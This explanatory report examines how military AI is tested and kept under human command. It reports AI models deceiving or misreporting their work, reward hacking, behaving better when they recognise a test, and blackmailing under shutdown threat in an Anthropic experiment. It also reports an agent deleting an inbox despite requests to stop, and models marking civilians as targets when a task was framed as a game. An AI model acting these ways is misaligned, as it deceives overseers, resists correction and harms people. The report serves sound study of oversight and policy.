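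The second is goal misgeneralisation. The score is correct, but an agent can earn it during training while pursuing a different goal from the intended one. In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. No number of tests on the original courses would have exposed the wrong goal. CNAS suggests that a military system trained for tactical success could similarly disregard the risk of escalating a war.

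Errors caused by misalignment can also accumulate instead of cancelling out. If 100 supply decisions are each wrong by one tonne in a random direction, many of the errors cancel out and the total is typically about 10 tonnes. The total is 100 tonnes if a wrong goal pushes every error in the same direction.

Greater capability can make a wrong goal more dangerous, but more capable models are not always more misaligned, because developers' remedies sometimes keep up. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and so also rewards it for exploiting any loophole it finds. CNAS reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to exploiting such loopholes, known as reward hacking, and that later models from both companies were more capable but misbehaved less.

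### When a model recognises a test

Unlike vehicle detectors, large language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI, and may recognise the signs of a test. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more.

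Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate *v* when it recognises a test and at a rate *u* when it does not. The tests will then measure

*av* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

If *a* is 80 per cent, *v* is zero and *u* is 5 per cent, the tests will show a rate of 1 per cent. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5 per cent.

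Those results are for models from 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so the percentages may not hold for a current model. The problem is still serious for armed forces, because their exercises are full of clues that the events aren't real. Staff label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and scenarios often use invented countries. Testers could remove these clues on a closed network and compare the model's behaviour with and without them.

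Critics argue that alarming laboratory results come from contrived situations. In June 2025 Anthropic gave leading models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair. When threatened with shutdown, the models regularly resorted to blackmail. The researchers accepted that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many pressures to misbehave. CNAS says models have so far behaved worse in experiments than in use.

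Less dramatic failures occur in realistic conditions, though. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that resembled real use and found that some of its answers contradicted its written reasoning. It had invented facts and citations, and claimed to have done things it had not. An intelligence officer would find such false claims harder to catch than blackmail.

Testers can look for this behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but buyers could easily make that check unreliable. If a defence ministry rejects any model whose reasoning mentions deception, developers may train the model to stop mentioning it, and the deception may continue unseen. CNAS therefore warns against penalising models for what their reasoning reveals. It also recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can help check another's. Richard and colleagues similarly warn that agents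 built on the same model can all fail at once for the same reason.

### Honesty, harmlessness and war

A military planner may want a model to write false radio messages to mislead an enemy about where an attack will come. A model with ordinary commercial training in honesty and harmlessness might refuse or produce something useless. If the developer trains it to deceive on request, it may also start to deceive in other work, including reports to its own commander.

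A 2025 Anthropic experiment, cited by CNAS, provides some evidence for that second danger. Models that learned to cheat for rewards became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. Standard safety training then made them behave well on familiar kinds of requests but not on others.

The same research suggests a possible remedy. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the bad behaviour did not spread in the same way. Developers might similarly teach a model that deceiving an enemy is permitted for certain users and purposes. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the experiment tested cheating for rewards, not military deception.

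Even a well-trained model would need information about who is asking. Developers now write specifications that rank the authority of different instructions, but a model that receives only text cannot verify a user's rank or clearance, so the surrounding software has to. Testers must also try each sensitive request as an authorised user, an unauthorised user and someone who falsely claims authority. A model that deceives in the first case may be working correctly, but the same answer in either of the other two would be a serious failure.

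### Civilians marked as targets

In November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco AI evaluation company whose customers include parts of the US government, published tests of how easily commercial models would help to pick targets. *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, describes three main experiments on models from eight companies.

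In the first experiment, the researchers created a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, ambulances and military vehicles. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* says they generated nearly 200 views like those from attack and surveillance drones. They asked the models to mark military targets, and sometimes told them the scene came from a video game. In the second experiment, they showed models similar scenes before and after simulated strikes. Many models kept marking civilians after the images showed people being hurt.

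For the third, the researchers used real satellite images of Minab, a town in southern Iran with a school next to a military compound. A US strike in February 2026 had hit the school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the images were from 2024 and 2025, and a wall had separated the school from the compound for years. The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military targets, and counted the school as marked if a box covered it or a point fell inside its outline.

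| Experiment | Model | Plain request | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone images: responses that marked any target | GPT-6 Astra | 6 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Drone images: responses that marked any target | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Minab: responses that marked the school | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Minab: responses that marked the school | Three OpenAI models | 0 of 32 each | 9, 11 and 13 of 32 |

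The drone percentages measure willingness rather than accuracy, because a response counts even if the model marked only a tank. Separate examples show that the models also made mistakes. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in one scene, and that several models marked surrendering soldiers.

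A company that wants to prevent misuse needs its public model to refuse these requests, whereas an armed force needs a model that answers them correctly. OpenAI's three models look best at Minab, but GPT-6 Astra rarely marked anything in the drone images when asked plainly, so their zeros may reflect refusals more than a better ability to recognise a school. When the same task was described as a game, they marked the school in 28 to 41 per cent of responses. A military version trained to refuse less might make that mistake even when the task isn't described as a game.

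The samples are also small. By the formula used for the vehicle detector, a model that never marks the school in 32 tries could still have a true marking rate of about 9 per cent. For Opus 5.5, the 95 per cent range for that rate is about 51 to 82 per cent. These ranges apply only to this location and this way of asking, so they do not show how often a model would mark other schools.

Vals also found that results changed greatly between versions. On satellite images, Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked any target in only 6 per cent of its responses, compared with 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. The researchers link this to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the document that guides Claude's behaviour, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but it does not prove that the revision caused the change, because developers change many things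 between versions. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. A defence customer could not have relied on an earlier version's results for either company.

Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the uses Vals simulated clearly broke its rules. It said it bans users who do this and was already working on more safeguards. It also argued that Vals had tested image recognition, not performance in a real operation, and that no current frontier model is reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google said they prohibit such uses, and OpenAI said it was developing further protection against misuse involving drones. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg. The Pentagon declined to discuss outside reports but said it rigorously verifies intelligence.

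Anthropic's point about real operations is fair. Vals did not simulate legal review, military procedure or human oversight, and had no access to the versions of the models that companies adapt for governments. Its study does not show that any of them played a part in the real strike. To judge the error rates, a military would also need to know how often trained analysts make the same mistakes with the same pictures.

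UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* adds that the models usually refused to make the decision to strike, and that general-purpose models are often too slow for a drone in flight. Vals saw a more immediate risk that someone would use these models to label huge amounts of combat video, then train a smaller targeting system on the labels. A model's mistake about an ambulance could then be passed on to a weapon that doesn't run the model.

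### Benchmarks for military judgement

Marking a school has a right answer, but most staff work is harder to score, and few public tests cover it. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found in a simple search of a preprint repository that studies of benchmarks for language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those covered cyberattacks or biological threats.

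CSIS proposes a shared Defense Benchmarking Suite, built by universities, companies and government. It would compare how well people do the same task with and without AI, in realistic exercises with poor information and an active opponent. Measures would include time saved, errors avoided and whether the options proposed respect the law of armed conflict. CSIS also wants militaries to assess a model as they would a junior staff officer, by how well it interprets the commander's intent and handles ambiguity.

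That comparison is useful for choosing tasks but risky for interpreting results. An officer who handles ten varied problems well will probably manage an eleventh, because people's abilities tend to be correlated in familiar ways. A model, by contrast, may write an excellent plan and then fail at a task any lieutenant could do.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests reveal little about how people and models behave together under stress and within a chain of command. It adds that training a model to please its users can encourage those users to defer to it. A benchmark that scores only the model's text would miss both problems, so the comparisons of people with and without AI are the more valuable part of CSIS's plan.

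### Simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models play commanders or national leaders. The model reads a situation and picks an action, the simulation updates, and the cycle repeats. In experiments by Jacquelyn Schneider's team at Stanford University, models consistently escalated, often as far as nuclear strikes. According to The Decoder's *AI wargame simulations show language models struggle to understand or model de-escalation*, the team suspects this is because books and articles describe wars in far more detail than crises that ended peacefully. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2, which are now so old that the results are weak evidence about current models.

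CSIS's Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark compares whether models lean towards escalation or cooperation when given the same scenarios, which are based on real international crises. Leaning one way is not necessarily a fault, since a firm response sometimes prevents a war that a concession would have led to.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) takes a more concrete approach. Its benchmark has models act as agents in a simulated conflict over several turns, and uses four measures based on humanitarian law and military doctrine, including how often a model selects civilian targets and how often it selects "dual-use" ones, such as a bridge that both civilians and troops need. Counting targets requires less judgement than rating how aggressive a decision was. Running the simulation over several turns can also show whether a model that respects the law at first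 stops doing so as the fighting gets worse.

All these simulations face the problem that Vals exposed. Several models did things in a supposed game that they had refused to do when the scene appeared real, so a wargame might exaggerate how readily a model would attack in a real crisis. It might also understate that readiness if the model recognises a safety test and behaves better than usual. Researchers could estimate both effects by presenting each scenario as a game, as a test and as live reports.

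## How a system in use is kept under human command

No test covers everything a system will meet in war, so commanders also need ways to control it once it is in use. Engineers can build limits into its software, commanders can reserve some decisions for people, and operators can question its output or switch it off. Each of these controls can fail under common wartime conditions.

### A monitor that can take over

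Run-time assurance pairs a complicated controller, such as a neural network that flies an aircraft, with a simpler one that engineers can check thoroughly. A separate monitor switches between them. Engineers first define a safety boundary using things the aircraft can measure, such as its height above the ground. Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the network's next command would take the aircraft and checks whether the simple controller could still keep it inside the boundary from there. The command goes through if it could; otherwise the monitor blocks it, and the simple controller flies the aircraft until it is safe again.

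Suppose a network has put an aircraft into a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second, and the simple controller can only pull up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Gravity cancels about 1 g of that, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of roughly 200²/(4 × 9.8), or 1,020 metres. It loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, before it levels out. If it takes half a second to start the manoeuvre, it drops another 50 metres. Allowing 50 metres more for errors in the map and instruments, the total is about 240 metres, and the monitor has to act at that height. Engineers must verify this calculation and the pull-up, but not the network.

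The US Air Force has had a system like this on F-16 fighters since 2014, although it monitors a human pilot instead of a network. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. Its designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so it intervenes only at the last moment. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the diving jet up while the instructor was still calling on the radio. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, has credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

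DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) had AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can run experimental flight software. The jet's safety system can disconnect an experimental controller that exceeds set limits, and pilots on board can also switch it off. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. In the September dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA reported that the pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, but did not announce who won. The flights are good evidence that a team can safely test untrusted software in a real fighter, but much weaker evidence about combat, where nobody enforces the safety rules of a training exercise.

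A monitor can only enforce a boundary that it can measure. It can enforce a height limit with an altimeter, but no instrument measures whether a lorry is civilian. To recognise a civilian lorry, the monitor needs its own classifier, which may make the same mistakes as the one it is checking. An enemy can also interfere with the measurements. If false satellite signals make a drone place itself five kilometres too far east, the monitor will keep it inside an area five kilometres west of the permitted one.

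The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. For an attack drone, this can be holding fire, but a ship under missile attack is not safe if it holds fire. The Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask the operator. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. A weapon that cannot reach its operator has to stop, so commanders may lose many attacks they would have approved.

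### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

A monitor can keep a weapon inside an area, but someone still has to decide what it may attack there. The main American policy on such decisions is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects each target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon may then carry out the attack itself.

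Both kinds must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Developers have to test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show what the system is doing and include clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding:

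| Weapon | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | Selects the targets | No |
| Defends a base or vehicle with people in it by shooting at objects, such as missiles, in a sudden or massed attack | Supervises and can stop it | No |
| Defends deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects | Supervises and can stop it | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects | Activates it | No |
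| Any other autonomous weapon | Activates it, and in some designs can stop it | Yes |

Among other things, the reviewers must confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that engineers can quickly reprogram the system, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the expected targets requires a new review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the testing rules and the law of war still apply.

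None of this requires a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds targets by itself. The directive explicitly provides for weapons that select and engage targets on their own. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive, which may describe current practice but not everything the text allows. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. British policy is no more precise, calling for "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

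Which of the two kinds a weapon belongs to also depends on how an armed force chooses to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission under supervision, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive partly covers this problem by requiring the senior review for a weapon with both modes, even if its crew normally selects the targets.

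In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous. The directive rules out a general class of targets, and even a particular model of tank, so it is clearer about how narrow a group of targets must be than the article suggests. But it does not resolve the case of the scattered formation, and a drone that searches for "those tanks" may in practice attack any tank it finds nearby.

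A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). No revised text had surfaced in news coverage by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest publicly known.

Congress may settle part of the question first. A Senate bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels either. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who led the work on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he worries less about the revision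 because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still wants Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force.

Before a weapon is fielded, the directive calls for programmes to have a way of detecting changes in its surroundings, data and use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive.

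### Software that only gives advice

The directive applies only to weapon systems. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Like the control categories in MIL-STD-882E, the directive can therefore treat the same vehicle detector differently depending on its use. It requires senior review if the detector chooses targets for a loitering munition, but not if it only lists targets for an officer to approve.

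Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software shapes a decision before a person sees it, whereas policymakers have assumed that it leaves the decision to the person. In their main example, an analyst asks for ways to strike a target that is about to move. The software suggests a nearby weapon, reports that it has a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, a military lawyer and the commander then weigh the risk of the target escaping against the risk to civilians.

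The three human checks may not be independent, because all three people may rely on the same estimate. If the software has missed a family in the next building, a careful lawyer will apply the law correctly to the wrong facts. None of the three will see a safer option that the software left off the list unless somebody looks for it.

The memo recommends that the Pentagon name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. Operators would carefully review every such target at each stage, and the software would keep readable records of its reasoning. Lawyers would also review the software as a means of warfare. Naming an accountable person is the easiest of these measures to put into practice. Careful review requires enough staff, and models' written reasoning can be unreliable, as OpenAI found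 with GPT-5.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes broadening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs other weapons. Such software can select and engage targets from a computer far from any missile. The proposal would help with systems that act by themselves, but would only partly close the gap the memo describes. Software that only makes suggestions would fall outside the new definition, because an officer who approves 60 suggestions an hour is still intervening. The Pentagon could instead apply the same rules to any software whose output regularly leads to the use of force, whether or not a person clicks "approve".

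### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

A person with full authority to reject an automated system's suggestion may still follow it when it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

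Professionals make similar mistakes, though experience reduces them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was correct, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

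*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that they believed came from a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Participants' choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be.

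The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results do not predict how often an air-defence crew will make a mistake. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators overconfident. Training should therefore include cases in which the system is wrong, and operators should sometimes give their own answer before they see the machine's. Crews also need to understand what the system is doing. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) points out that people were in the loop when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

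An operator who notices a mistake needs a reliable way to stop the system. CNAS mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent began rapidly deleting her inbox and continued despite her requests to stop. Unlike a request, a switch that cuts the agent's access to its tools works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, provided that the switch's signal can reach the system. Staff must also be able to carry on without the system. If they have forgotten how to build a target list by hand, a commander in the middle of a battle will be reluctant to switch the system off.

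### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of rushed review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and on the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though an earlier check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

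The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The six officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to examine the system or its records. But the officers described similar practices, which is significant evidence, and a rule requiring independent checks does not prove that busy analysts carried them out. Records of how long each review took, what the analysts opened and how many names they rejected could largely settle the dispute. Any military that relies on human review could keep such records and let an independent inspector see them.

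If a 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would have been wrong. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors, since most men in Gaza were not militants.

### How much time reviewers have

The time available for each check depends on how many targets there are, how many people review them and how many checks each target needs. If *r* reviewers are on duty at every moment of the day, *n* targets arrive in 24 hours and each target needs *k* checks, the average time per check is

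86,400*r* / (*nk*) seconds.

NOTUS repeats reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran in 2026. If each attack had one target and all the checks took place that day, the times would be:

| Reviewers on duty | One check per target | Three checks per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
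| 50 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |

These are averages, and targets rarely arrive evenly. If half of the 1,000 targets came in three hours and each was checked once, each of ten reviewers would have about three and a half minutes per target. A single reviewer spending 20 seconds per target could approve all 1,000 in under six hours.

The table does not show how long American staff spent. Planners may have prepared and checked many of the targets months before the war, which would have given them far more time. But facts can change after an early check, so someone still has to check them again shortly before the strike.

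A military can use the formula to decide how fast it may attack. Suppose each target needs three checks, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. A thousand targets a day would then require 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 125 people working eight-hour shifts. With only ten on duty, the limit would be 240 targets a day. A commander who orders more than that is in effect deciding to shorten the checks.

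### When another check costs lives

Opponents of extra checks argue that such checks can lose battles. CSIS expects that people will not keep up with the amount of data and the pace of decisions when thousands of drones fight at once, and warns that Russia is learning from fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. CSIS also maintains that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, so the size of Russia's lead is unclear. CNAS likewise expects that people will not be able to supervise everything AI does and will have to trust it.

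The argument is strongest for defence against fast weapons. Missiles flying at 300 metres a second would reach a ship about 67 seconds after its radar detected them 20 kilometres away. One operator facing eight missiles would have about eight seconds to approve each shot, and less after allowing time for the ship's own missiles to reach them. It is safer for the crew to decide beforehand when to activate the defence and where it may fire, then watch for mistakes. Directive 3000.09 exempts such systems from senior review for similar reasons, but they must still pass tests because they can shoot down friendly aircraft.

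Supporters of speed should not confuse approval to field a system with approval to fire it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay when they approve equipment for shooting down drones. The order allows temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and discourages services from repeating each other's safety reviews. Those changes could get useful equipment to a threatened base sooner, but the order leaves the rules for using that equipment unchanged, so it does not support removing a check on an individual target.

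A mobile missile launcher is a harder case. Suppose software identifies 100 targets as launchers, but three are civilian lorries. A two-minute check catches two of the lorries but lets five launchers escape. If each launcher would soon fire at a city, the check may lead to more deaths than it prevents. If the launchers are empty and far from the front, it probably won't. Staff can reduce the number of launchers that escape by checking the surroundings while the weapon is on its way, as long as they can still call it off.

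The argument is weakest for planned strikes on buildings and for long lists of suspected militants. A warehouse will usually still be there in 20 minutes. A suspect may move, but staff can check his identity long before they have a chance to attack him, so they rarely need to limit the review to 20 seconds. When reviewers fall behind on this work, the commander can add staff or attack fewer targets.

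## How the demand for speed cuts into safety work

A commander may shorten a check because a target is about to move. In the United States, the Pentagon's leadership now also demands speed, and this affects tests done long before a battle. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out the policy in a memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026).

### The argument of the memorandum

Hegseth claims that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade. American companies lead in building AI models, so he wants the armed forces to use those models before rivals catch up. He expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He tells officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

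He does not define "alignment". Most readers will read it as AI researchers use it, but in a paragraph about the pace of work it could also mean agreement between offices. He does not estimate either risk.

An official could rank the two risks correctly and still not know how long to test a particular system. Suppose one more week of testing has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people, so that the week saves two lives on average. The test is worth doing if a week's delay causes one death, but not if it causes five. The answer varies from system to system, and an official who follows a general rule in favour of speed decides before anyone has examined the system.

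### Where the time comes from

Four of Hegseth's orders bear directly on testing:

| Order | Step at risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days of public release | Trials with real users | Time for little except automated tests |
| Let a monthly board waive requirements that no statute imposes | Any step that rests on department policy | A programme can skip the step |
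| Report each project's speed of deployment every month | Finding and fixing faults | Careful programmes look slow |
| Collect users' feedback within days and send out updates quickly | Operational tests before fielding | Users find the faults in service |

Hegseth tells the Pentagon's AI office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables" deployment within 30 days. The 30-day rule therefore requires that the Pentagon be able to deploy models in that time, not that it deploy every model. But he also makes this a primary criterion for buying models, which puts a supplier that asks for longer tests at a disadvantage.

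The 30-day period starts on the day of public release, which may be the first day that independent testers see the model. Engineers also need part of that time to get security approval and connect the model to military networks. Testers can run an automated benchmark overnight, but they will struggle to fit in a trial with real analysts.

Testers also have more models to evaluate. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 a year and would be evaluating two or three at any time, each with a 30-day deadline. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 kept that deadline. It also named assurance as one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point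 out that it made no office responsible for the work and directed no money to it.

The waiver board is under the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow hiring and contracting. In a speech that month, quoted in the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

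The board cannot waive requirements set by an act of Congress. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) notes that federal law requires field tests of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions. It is less clear how such a law applies to a language model that the Pentagon buys as a service. Much of the test programme for the vehicle detector rests on department policy instead. The board could in principle waive parts of the manual on operational tests of AI, including its red-team attacks and plans for drift, because the manual is a policy document.

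Some waivers would do no harm, such as one for a security review that another service has already done. But a board set up to remove barriers may waive the use of a secret test set as readily as a duplicate form. Hegseth does not require the board to publish its waivers or to check later how the exempted systems performed.

Monthly reports on speed cut into safety work in a less obvious way. Suppose two managers are each developing a vehicle detector, and only one spends three weeks collecting images of vehicles in snow. That manager's project looks slower in the next report, while the benefit appears only if the unit using the detector later goes somewhere cold. Hegseth also wants figures on use and "mission impact", which could in principle include mistakes, but he does not ask for error rates.

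The last order replaces some testing before use with learning during use. That can work well for some equipment, but people have to notice and report faults. The Pentagon had also cut the staff of its operational test office in 2025, which left fewer independent testers.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) why competitors might cut safety even though all of them fear a disaster. In their model, *n* teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

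*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster that harms every team equally.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

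Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1, both teams know these numbers, and *e* is 1. If A takes full precautions, it scores 0.5. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.6, which gives it almost a 60 per cent chance of a safe victory, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.4, where it scores 1.1 and B could not win even by dropping every precaution. A then wins the race, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

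If *e* is 0.5, A can keep its safety level at 0.8. B could still win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4, but it would expect to gain no more from that than from letting A win. The chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. In general, a leader whose capability exceeds the second team's by Δ can keep a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

The teams may know less than this. If they know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), again up to 1. If each knows only its own, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

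| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 3 | 33 per cent | 50 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 5 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because each team has more rivals that might overtake it. The exception is when enmity between teams is very low and each knows only its own capability. An extra team can then reduce the risk slightly, because the best of three is likely to be more capable than the best of two.

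Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. Their model is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because teams that can see a close race cut their precautions to win it. However, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own when μ and *e* are lower. A defence ministry therefore cannot conclude that hiding its progress will make its rivals careful.

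The model also suggests that a competitor that is ahead can use its lead to take more time over safety. Hegseth says the United States is ahead in military AI, but he wants the armed forces to use that position to go faster.

### Does the winner take everything?

In the model, one team wins the whole prize. This fits a few kinds of military competition. An AI system might decide a conflict by itself if it could disable a rival's nuclear forces or command networks before the rival responded, or if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. A contest between companies for one large contract also has a single winner, although a failure would not harm all the bidders equally.

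Most military AI is different, because a good vehicle detector is still useful to an army that fields one second. Hegseth himself describes a race with no finish in sight. If a new model arrives after 90 days instead of 30, the forces use the older one for 60 more days. That could be serious in a war, or if the new model is far better, but it does not give a rival permanent victory. Steckler draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that states gain a military advantage by spreading a technology through their forces, not only by inventing it.

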